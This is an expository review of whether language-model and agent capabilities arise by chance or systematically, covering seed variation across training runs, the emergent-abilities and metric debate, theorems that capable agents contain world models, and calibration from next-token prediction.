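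A skill can therefore be a matter of chance under one description and regular under another. Whether a small model learned the repetition task depended on its seed, but all the models with 160 million weights learned it, though when they did so varied from seed to seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that smooth changes in the odds of learning a skill, measured across seeds, can look like sudden breakthroughs. Many skills depend much less on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found that three seeds gave similar results for most of the grammatical patterns it tested.

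We can loosen the description further, from a named skill to "some skill of this kind". Nautilus' *Chasing Coincidences* illustrates the difference with someone who reaches down in a meadow to touch a blade of grass. They are extremely unlikely to touch a particular blade among the millions there, but they will certainly touch one.

### A thousand skills at 1% each

Suppose there are 1,000 skills that developers have not aimed for, and each has an independent 1% chance of appearing in a given model. A model will have 10 of these skills on average, and about 96% of models will have between 4 and 16. The chance that a model has at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

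If a model has an independent 1% chance of acquiring each of 1,000 possible unplanned skills, "Models of this kind acquire about ten unplanned skills" is a dependable law, even though the model was unlikely to acquire any particular skill it ended up with. A second model would probably also have about ten, but rarely the same ones, since the expected overlap between the two lists is 1,000 × 0.01², or a tenth of a skill.

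The mathematics magazine Plus describes everyday coincidences as a large number N of possible events, each with a small probability p. The expected number that occur is N × p, which can be large even if p is tiny. According to MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, if we call one-in-a-million events surprising, we should expect close to 100,000 surprising events a year in the United States.

Reporting only the successes makes this routine rate look remarkable. An engineer might test all 1,000 skills, find ten and describe only those. The probability that a model would have those particular ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. That figure would be significant if the engineer had named the ten in advance, but the engineer chose them after seeing the results, and testing nearly any other model would have produced a similar list.

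Readers can't work out the success rate from a list of successes alone. Ten successes could come from 1,000 tests, from 10,000, or from a model that passed every test. Barve and Wagner avoided this problem with their simulated metabolisms by counting the failures too.

The assumption that the skills are independent also matters a great deal. Real skills share parts, and in-context learning alone helps with many tasks. If the 1,000 skills came in ten bundles of 100, and each bundle had a 1% chance of appearing whole, the expected number of unplanned skills would still be ten. But the chance of a model having any would fall to 9.6%, and most models that had any would have exactly 100, which an observer might count as 100 happy accidents when only one had occurred.

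The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the rate is 1%. If each skill instead had a chance of one in 100,000, only one model in 100 would have any of them. Large numbers can explain why some improbable skill turned up, but only given a rate.

### Can a deterministic training run be lucky?

A computer that runs the same program on the same data with the same seed should produce the same weights every time. One could therefore object that the result had a probability of 1 and involved no luck. In practice, hardware can introduce small variations, but engineers can remove them, so the objection needs a better answer.

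On the modal account, even a deterministic outcome can be lucky. *On luck and modality* gives the example of a deterministic dice roll, which has a probability of 1 but may still be lucky because a small change to the throw would have changed the result. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested networks for this kind of sensitivity in *The Butterfly Effect*. They removed all randomness from training, made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both in exactly the same way. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same alteration later in training was not.

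The experiment tested whether two trained copies of a network had reached different solutions by moving in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and measuring how far the loss rose along the way. The copies performed similarly, so the experiment shows that the particular solution is fragile. A skill might still be present in both solutions, and finding out would require testing for it directly.

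The objection is stronger against claims about probability. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) rejects what it calls the orthodox view, that a probability in a deterministic world only measures someone's ignorance. It argues that real chance can exist at a coarser level of description. At the finest level, each past allows only one future, but a coarse description covers many fine-grained states, which can lead to different futures. An event described only as a coin toss can have a 1/2 chance of heads, even though the exact starting motion determines the result. Likewise, the description "a small model trained on this corpus" covers some runs that learn the repetition task and some that don't.

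Researchers can use success rates without settling that dispute. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a fixed share of them produce the skill. An engineer who already knew the result of every seed would report the same share.

An engineer who knows the results, however, can choose among them, and that can remove the luck. Bhogal points out that drawing the number 11 from three urns is no coincidence if someone has heated those balls to make them easy to find. Similarly, an engineer might train 100 models and release the only one that has a certain skill. The skill appeared in that run by chance, but the released model has it because the engineer selected for it.

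### What a systematic explanation must provide

A full record of one training run explains why one model has a skill, but a systematic explanation has to apply to models nobody has trained yet, so it needs to specify four things.

A claim that a capability is lucky must identify the capability, including the inputs and what counts as success. Researchers should define these before they see the results, since otherwise they can adjust the description until some model fits it. Other people can check whether another model "gets 95% of two-digit sums right", but not whether it "has some feeling for numbers".

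A claim that a capability is lucky must also state the architecture, model size, data, objective and length of training, and what the researchers allowed to vary. The same event can look inevitable or fragile depending on which conditions are held fixed, as the buried treasure example shows.

A claim that a capability is systematic must also include how often it appears under the stated conditions, counting the runs that fail. The rate need not be high. "The capability appears in three runs out of ten" is a systematic claim, although it doesn't predict the result of any single run. But small samples can mislead. If the true failure rate is one in four, all ten runs in a sample will still succeed about 6% of the time.

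Finally, it must include what would remove the capability or make it rarer. Otherwise, the list of conditions may include many that have nothing to do with the skill. De Rizzo's example shows why a regular pattern is not enough. If two photons travel at the same speed in a vacuum, we could say that each travelled at the speed of light. But only the general rule that all photons in a vacuum travel at that speed shows that the match is no coincidence.

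Baherwani and colleagues propose a general rule of this sort for the repetition task. The skill appears when several attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on, learn particular patterns. The researchers copied those patterns into a checkpoint from just before the skill appeared and recovered most of the later performance. This is good evidence that the checkpoint lacked the skill because it lacked the patterns. To establish what would remove the skill, they would also need to prevent models from forming the patterns and see whether those models fail at repetition even at the sizes where all ten had succeeded.

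## Mathematical proofs that an objective implies an unscored capability

If a theorem shows that every system with a good enough score has a certain capability, researchers don't need to train many models to find out how often it appears. Such a capability looks like luck only to people who haven't seen the proof. Researchers have recently proved several theorems of this kind about agents and language models. How much each theorem explains depends on what score it requires and whether real training reaches it.

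### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals. Their agents observe the state of their surroundings, receive a goal and pick an action. The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

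The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ = 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The theorem says that the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, then determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

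√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A full set of these estimates is a predictive world model because it is enough to simulate the results of any series of actions. The regret bound measures only success at goals, not the accuracy of predictions.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimates. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and we want to find this number from the robot's behaviour alone. We give the robot an either-or goal in which it raises one arm and then pushes the door ten times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so the only decision that affects its chances is which arm to raise.

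| k | At most k openings (left arm) | More than k openings (right arm) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | left |

A perfect robot switches arms at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate is exactly right partly by chance, because any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch. More pushes would narrow the range.

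An imperfect robot may choose the worse option when the two options' probabilities are close. With δ = 0.4, it can choose an option that has at least 60% of the better option's probability. The left arm just meets that threshold at k = 2, so the robot might switch there, which would give us an estimate of 0.2. With δ = 0.9, it could switch anywhere from k = 1 to k = 5.

For any δ below 1, the maximum error shrinks towards zero as the depth of the goals increases, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps to the bound on long enough goals. But when δ = 0.5, the formula requires a depth of about 8,400 to guarantee an error below 0.01 for the door.

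The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 attempts, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001, and an agent with a limited horizon need not be more accurate than that.

Agents whose goals concern only the next state need no world model. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is perfect, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

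### Agents that fall short of the optimum

The obvious objection is that real training doesn't guarantee a regret bound, least of all one that covers every goal up to a great depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this for agents that act only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it breaks the bound. Intuitively, this is because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 95% as well as possible at each of 50 independent stages does only about 8% as well as possible overall.

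This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the maximum depth in advance and whose proof needs the regret bound to hold only for a small family of about n goals like the ones about the door. But it suggests that we should expect patchy world models. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent's success at web tasks often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that errors elsewhere may not matter.

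They therefore offer a guarantee for one transition at a time. If an agent does well on the goals that isolate a particular transition, its choices determine that transition's probability with an error of roughly 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, however it does on other goals. But their procedure for certifying a transition takes the true probability as an input, so it can be used to check an agent's model of a known environment but can't be used to learn how an unknown one works.

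Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break their assumption. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. With goals based on 50 repetitions, a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities, with a mean error of 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced.

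These results are stronger evidence that the extraction procedure works than that training produces world models. The test agents were designed to learn an explicit world model from experience and plan with it, so the experiment showed that the procedure can find an existing model. This does not establish whether an imperfect agent would develop a world model without being designed to.

### Chance and hidden states

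The original theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that act partly at random, he requires δ to be below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices give no information about the door. Below that limit, an agent has to favour the better arm whenever the difference between the two arms is large enough. In his example, the true probability is 0.35, the goal involves 20 attempts, and δ = 0.2. The agent may change its preference at 5, 6 or 7 successes, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

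The result for hidden states applies even to a robot whose sensors give the same reading everywhere, so it never knows where it is. Because the goals set no time limit, the robot can act optimally by wandering at random until it reaches the door and pushes it. But it still has to raise the correct arm at the start, which requires its policy to reflect how often the door opens.

Cifuentes notes that this depends on defining the goals by what really happens, so that the robot can achieve one without ever detecting it. If the goals were defined only by the robot's sensor readings, a robot with useless sensors could be optimal without any information about the door. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

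He also found that simpler goals suffice, in which the robot chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. The chance that the door opens on one push is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the chance of four is 0.240. A perfect robot would therefore prefer betting on three failures to betting on one opening, but would prefer one opening to four failures. Those two choices alone show that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

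An agent may also have to work out which of several environments it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies what it must then keep in memory. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive in the lobby with different memories, because otherwise it would turn the same way in each. The exact threshold for "nearly" depends on how likely the agent is to reach the lobby, how much a delay reduces the value of later rewards, and how much reward it loses by turning the wrong way.

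Success implies only that the agent remembers the differences between the buildings that can change the best action. To derive a fuller model of each environment, Yamin and colleagues also had to assume that the agent's memory is good enough to predict its prospects on a rich set of one-step test goals.

### A world model that nothing uses

A policy can contain a capability implied by the objective without the agent using it. Richens and colleagues state that they proved the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

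Suppose the robot's policy is a table that lists the correct action for every goal and every history. Anyone can recover the door's probability by finding the row where the entry changes from "right" to "left". But no entry contains the probability, and no part of the robot compares neighbouring rows to work it out. If the robot were given a type of goal that is missing from the table, the other rows would not help it.

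Richens and colleagues suggest that implicit world models may account for emergent capabilities, since a system that had to learn a model for its training tasks could also use it for tasks it wasn't trained on. The world model would contain enough information in principle, but the system would also need a way to apply it to the new task, and the theorem doesn't show that it has one. Researchers can look inside a network to check whether later computations use a world model, and they have found some cases where they do.

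The theorem shows more than the best-known earlier result, the good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and colleagues explain, the 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, but a controller that did the same thing in every situation would meet the theorem's standard, and nobody could use that controller to predict anything.

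### Next-token prediction and longer passages

Language models are trained with a loss that scores one token at a time, so a model could in principle make tiny errors at each token that add up to nonsense over a whole sentence or calculation. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that minimising the loss prevents this for one family of networks, at least over passages of limited length.

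A test reads a document up to some point, together with the next k tokens, and answers yes or no. For example, it might answer yes whenever those k tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. We run the test at every position in the documents, on both the real continuation and the model's continuation of the same opening. The test's advantage is the difference between its average rates of "yes" on the two. If it answers yes for 2% of the real continuations and 12% of the model's, its advantage is 0.1.

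The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which process text in order and carry information forward in a working memory. Developers first fix the window k, a tolerance ε, and limits on the size and running time of the tests. They train a network to the lowest loss possible at its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k per token, they keep the smaller network. Otherwise they try the next size up. No test within the limits can then distinguish the chosen network's text from the training text with an advantage above ε. If the developers pick the starting size at random from a wide enough range, training two networks is enough at least 90% of the time.

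The proof uses any successful test to build a better language model. If a test has an advantage of α, we can change the model to give less probability to continuations the test flags. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, and that a slightly larger network can carry out the modified calculation. So if no slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss, no such test exists, not even one that nobody has thought of.

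For a ten-token window and an advantage of 0.1, the guaranteed saving is about 0.00036 bits per token, less than half of what the imaginary model saved by learning to add. The loss therefore indirectly scores anything that a small test can check within a short passage, such as grammatical agreement or a step in a derivation. But it rewards matching the training text rather than being correct, so if 2% of the sums in the corpus are wrong, a model that passes every test will also get about 2% of its sums wrong.

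Because the advantage is an average over the whole corpus, the theorem is weak for rare skills. Suppose again that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. Only about one ten-token window in 1,000 will then contain an answer, so a model that got every sum wrong would give an arithmetic test an advantage of about 0.001. The tolerance would have to be smaller than that to exclude such a model. The theorem's limit on the network's size is proportional to (ℓ + k)k²/ε⁴, where ℓ is the maximum size of the tests, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies it by 100 million. Real models learn simple addition at far smaller sizes, so this theorem probably doesn't explain why they learn it.

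The optimality assumption is also stronger here than for the agents. The developers must reach the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, measured on the true distribution of text rather than a finite sample. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text it would take.

Another difficulty is that the network's running time may need to grow exponentially with the length of the window. Their example is a document that gives a large number and then its prime factors. A small test can multiply the proposed factors and check that they are prime, but there is no known fast way to find them. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing the network an enormous amount of computation per token. A network with a realistic time limit could have the lowest loss possible under that limit and still fail the test.

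### Confidence that matches accuracy

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied a capability that doesn't require training to come close to the lowest possible loss. Suppose we ask a language model for the capital of France 50 times. It may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or occasionally "Rome". If we group the answers by meaning, the share of the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, on questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

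Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, but it penalises poor calibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. We could adjust it on those questions by lowering the total probability of the largest group to 60% and raising the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. This would lower the loss by 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3), or about 0.033 bits per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

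This condition is local, so a model can meet it while far from the best possible loss, as long as no improvement of this particular type remains. For example, a small model that gets most trivia questions wrong can still meet it by spreading its answers widely on the questions it tends to get wrong.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which seems plausible but nobody has proved in general. They then ask when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must start adjusting at the first token. Before it begins, it therefore needs an estimate of how often it will give each answer. They proved that a small extra circuit could make the adjustment if the model had such estimates throughout its answer, but they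 did not prove that gradient descent would find that circuit.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or training on human preferences, because these use a different objective. The same is true when a model reasons step by step before answering, because it usually can't predict at the start which answer it will reach.

They checked these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

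Many of the models with further training were overconfident. The clearest comparison involved three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, with the same type of loss as pretraining, were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained on preferences was much less well calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning spoiled the base models' calibration on maths. They became unexpectedly underconfident on school-level problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. The same models were calibrated on maths when they had to answer immediately, so the subject wasn't the cause.

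Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five base models of different sizes to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. Calibration was better where the add-on learned this easily. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation from a single set of maths problems. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, so poor calibration on questions designed around common misconceptions, for example, would not count against it.

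Their paper calls calibration a "byproduct" of next-token prediction, but it isn't one in the biologists' sense, because poor calibration raises the loss. Calibration was a hidden requirement of the objective until someone worked out the connection.

### When the objective needs help from inductive bias

Sometimes even the best possible score doesn't determine which capability a network acquires. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) analysed such a case. They define a network as having a world model if it recovers the hidden variables that produced its data, which is different from defining a world model as a set of transition probabilities.

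Pictures of a room might depend on two such variables, whether the lamp is on and whether the door is open, each written as +1 or −1. A network could represent the room as "lamp" and "door". It could also use "lamp" and "match", where match is lamp × door and is +1 when the two agree. Each pair contains all the information in the other, so a network could answer every question about the room perfectly with either, and the training score would not favor the natural pair, "lamp" and "door".

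Zhang and colleagues therefore add an assumption about inductive bias, that among all the solutions that fit the data, training picks the one with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation and the calculations that use it. Any function of such variables is a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in its longest product. For example, "Is the door open?" has degree 1 for a network that represents lamp and door, but degree 2 for a network that represents lamp and match, because that network has to multiply them.

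Whether this bias leads to the natural pair depends on the tasks. With a single task, the network never gains by building a separate representation, because solving the task directly is at least as simple. With many tasks, it can gain by using one representation for all of them. But if the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, every adequate representation is equally good on average, since each makes some tasks simple and others complicated. Zhang and colleagues proved that if simple functions of the true variables appear even slightly more often than in a uniform sample, the lowest-degree solution recovers exactly those variables as the number of tasks grows without limit, except that it may reorder them or flip their signs.

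The proof requires a few tasks whose correct answer is a hidden variable, so the objective occasionally scores the capability directly. Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks can be extremely rare, and they conjecture that they are unnecessary in many settings. The theorem also assumes that the network finds the simplest solution, whereas real networks only tend towards simple ones.

The architecture also affects what counts as simple. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a network with unsuitable building blocks, a scrambled version of the variables may be simpler than the true ones. In their example, standard networks fitted a curve closely within the training range but went wrong outside it. When they replaced half of the functions that make such a network nonlinear with straight-line and squaring functions, it continued the curve much more accurately. They made a similar change to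 a transformer that predicted the motion of objects. Both versions had almost no training error, but the modified one made better predictions for unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

The two transformers had almost equal scores but differed in how well they predicted unfamiliar motion, so the objective alone cannot have implied the better predictions. A proof that training had to produce such a capability must also make assumptions about the architecture and the mix of tasks, both of which developers can change.

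## Comparing models across sizes and random seeds

Researchers have proofs for only a few capabilities, and most of those proofs assume better scores than real training may reach. For other capabilities, they have to compare trained models, either across sizes, as in the dispute over "emergent abilities", or across repeated training runs of one design with different random seeds. Only repeated training shows directly how much a capability depends on chance, but it takes a lot of compute, and most studies of size have used a single model at each size.

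### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published tests. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores first clearly improved at 13 billion weights. In LaMDA, a Google model family, they first clearly improved at 68 billion.

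Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token prediction objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion weights without the major changes they had proposed.

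People also use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly, that nobody predicted, or that training did not explicitly include. None of these uses implies that the ability is fragile. If every model above 13 billion weights learned to add, whatever its seed, addition would still be emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. They also point out that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data may let smaller models acquire it.

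### How a harsh score creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of the jumps in ability as models grow come from how researchers score answers. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of getting each token right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability of an exact match (p¹⁰) |
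|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

If each of the first few increases in size raises p by ten percentage points, the number of wrong tokens falls by one each time. The exact-match score, which counts only fully correct answers, hardly changes at first and then rises steeply. A small test can miss the early progress entirely. With 100 questions, a model with p = 50% would score zero about nine times in ten.

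*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports a well-known result on three-digit addition: accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we treat the answer as three independent digits, accuracy on each digit was about 22%, 43% and 93%. On this rough calculation, per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 points per doubling after that, so it doesn't show the sudden acceleration seen in whole-answer accuracy.

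Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, performance improved smoothly with size. Even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match when the researchers used many more questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

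Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this effect themselves. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models that still scored near chance.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one score but improves steadily on another. The stricter score is sometimes more useful, because an invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong. If we reserve "capability" for things a system can do reliably, a capability may appear suddenly even though the underlying skills improve smoothly.

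Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore removes much of the surprise, but it has little bearing on the other kinds of luck. We can't tell from a smooth curve through one model at each size what would have happened with different seeds.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Some jumps remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Both scores showed the same turning point as ordinary accuracy, with performance improving once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

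*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not enable the smaller models to solve it. Even if a model has enough layers, training might fail to find the solution.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also starts from the observation that average loss falls smoothly as models grow. But *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) shows that a smooth average can conceal many sudden changes during training. If a model learns 1,000 skills at different times, and each one abruptly lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits, the loss will fall by a whole bit in steps too small to notice. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, Kangaslahti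 and colleagues separated the changes in loss by the direction in which the weights were moving. This revealed when the model learned to carry a digit, which they could not identify from the ordinary loss curves.

### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues object that most of this debate has little to do with emergence as complexity scientists understand it. In that field, emergence is a reorganisation of a system that makes it possible to predict the system's behaviour from a simpler description, whether or not anything changes abruptly. For example, we can predict how water will flow from its pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule.

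They list five conditions and use the word when at least some of them hold:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation
- the system passes through a rapid transition, as matter does when it changes phase
- the system uses compressed internal representations
- it develops new internal building blocks for encoding regularities
- it can apply what it learned on one task to others

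Test scores alone can't establish most of these, so a claim that a language model has an emergent capability would need evidence from inside the network.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, it comes from parts that follow simple rules. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed it to. Language models are a "knowledge-in" case because they absorb structure from a complicated body of text. Familiar words such as "learning" describe most of their abilities well enough, as when a model can translate because its corpus contained translations.

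Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is, but he considers the models' abilities genuinely emergent. He attributes them to the interactions of many simple parts in a system very sensitive to its starting point. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random values. The skills may survive such a change, as with the altered networks that Kwok and colleagues trained, but researchers have to train and test many copies to find out how often they do.

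### Hundreds of copies of a small model

Zhao and colleagues did this with small transformers, using 250 seeds at each size for a counting task and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model read two numbers and had to write out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had lengths up to 30, and the main test used a length of 60. For addition, training problems had up to 35 digits and test problems had 40.

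The longer problems never appeared in training, so solving them could not lower the training loss. The single-layer counting models were almost perfect at length 30, but all failed at length 60.

At many larger sizes, models tended to handle the longer problems either well or badly, with relatively few in between. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, so whether one did well was a matter of luck.

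The proportion of successful models generally rose with size. For addition, the successful group appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity needed for the task. Increasing the size further mostly improved the odds of success and the accuracy of the successful models.

A gradual rise in the share of training runs that learn a skill can look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and a larger model size raises the share that succeed from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. Researchers who train one model at each size will usually see the most common score and may conclude that the larger size made the skill possible.

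Suppose a training run has a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of producing a capability at four increasing model sizes, and we train one model of each size. There is a 54% chance that we will see a single jump from failure to success, at any of three points. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. In the remaining cases, all four succeed or all four fail.

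Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in the same experiment. On the counting task, the results for seed 93 showed a sharp breakthrough as the networks grew, while those for seed 205 followed a nearly straight line. The seeds themselves don't explain this difference, because a given seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each curve therefore connects results from separate random initializations.

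If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, exact-match scoring might have created the two groups. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these losses over the test problems. This score changes continuously but is sensitive to the rare mistakes that an average over every token would dilute. The models still formed two groups, most clearly when successes and failures were fairly evenly balanced.

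Larger networks are not always more likely to learn a skill. As the counting networks got wider, with no added layers, their average accuracy fell before rising again. The successful models kept improving throughout this range, but for a time a smaller share of training runs produced them. The main change was in this success rate, so someone who looked only at the average might have wrongly concluded that larger networks were worse at the skill.

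### Two groups in language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reinitialized part of an existing one and trained it further. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then continued training all its weights on different mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, using 80 sets of random replacements for each mixture.

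MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses will score 25%. When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. All 80 copies of a model three times larger also reached that level when only 10% of their training data came from MMLU.

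The runs therefore differed mainly in whether the model learned to answer in the right format, though some of the successful models also recovered knowledge. Most of the weights came from the same pretrained network, so the experiment measures how much chance affects relearning a skill. Chance might matter more or less in a complete pretraining run.

The split was also visible in the models' loss on MMLU. According to a statistical test, a division this clear would appear less than one time in 1,000 if the models formed a single group. For the models trained on 5% MMLU data, separate groups were visible in the MMLU loss but not in accuracy. The training loss varied smoothly across the 80 seeds and showed no separate groups.

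Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" To produce it, a model has to move the main auxiliary verb to the front. The simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Every statement-and-question pair in the training data fitted both the correct rule and the wrong one. The models also had to copy other sentences. When 90% of these had a structure that encourages the correct rule, the accuracy of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Six-layer models applied a rule more consistently. Most reached 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

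In the counting, addition and grammar experiments, the training examples did not determine how a model should behave on the test, so the outcome depended on inductive bias and the seed. MMLU differs because training did score those questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small model's skills compete for limited capacity, and that the starting weights and the order of the data influence which ones it acquires.

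### When a skill appears

The seed can also affect when a model learns a skill. The 50 models that Baherwani and colleagues tested belong to Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published many checkpoints from each training run. For each model, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint that could continue a repeated list of numbers, meaning that its most likely next token was the right one. This point varied widely between seeds, but larger models reached it earlier on average. Some of the small models that never reached it might therefore have done so with more training.

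The probability a model gave the correct token typically stayed very low, then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Because probability is a continuous score, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause these jumps.

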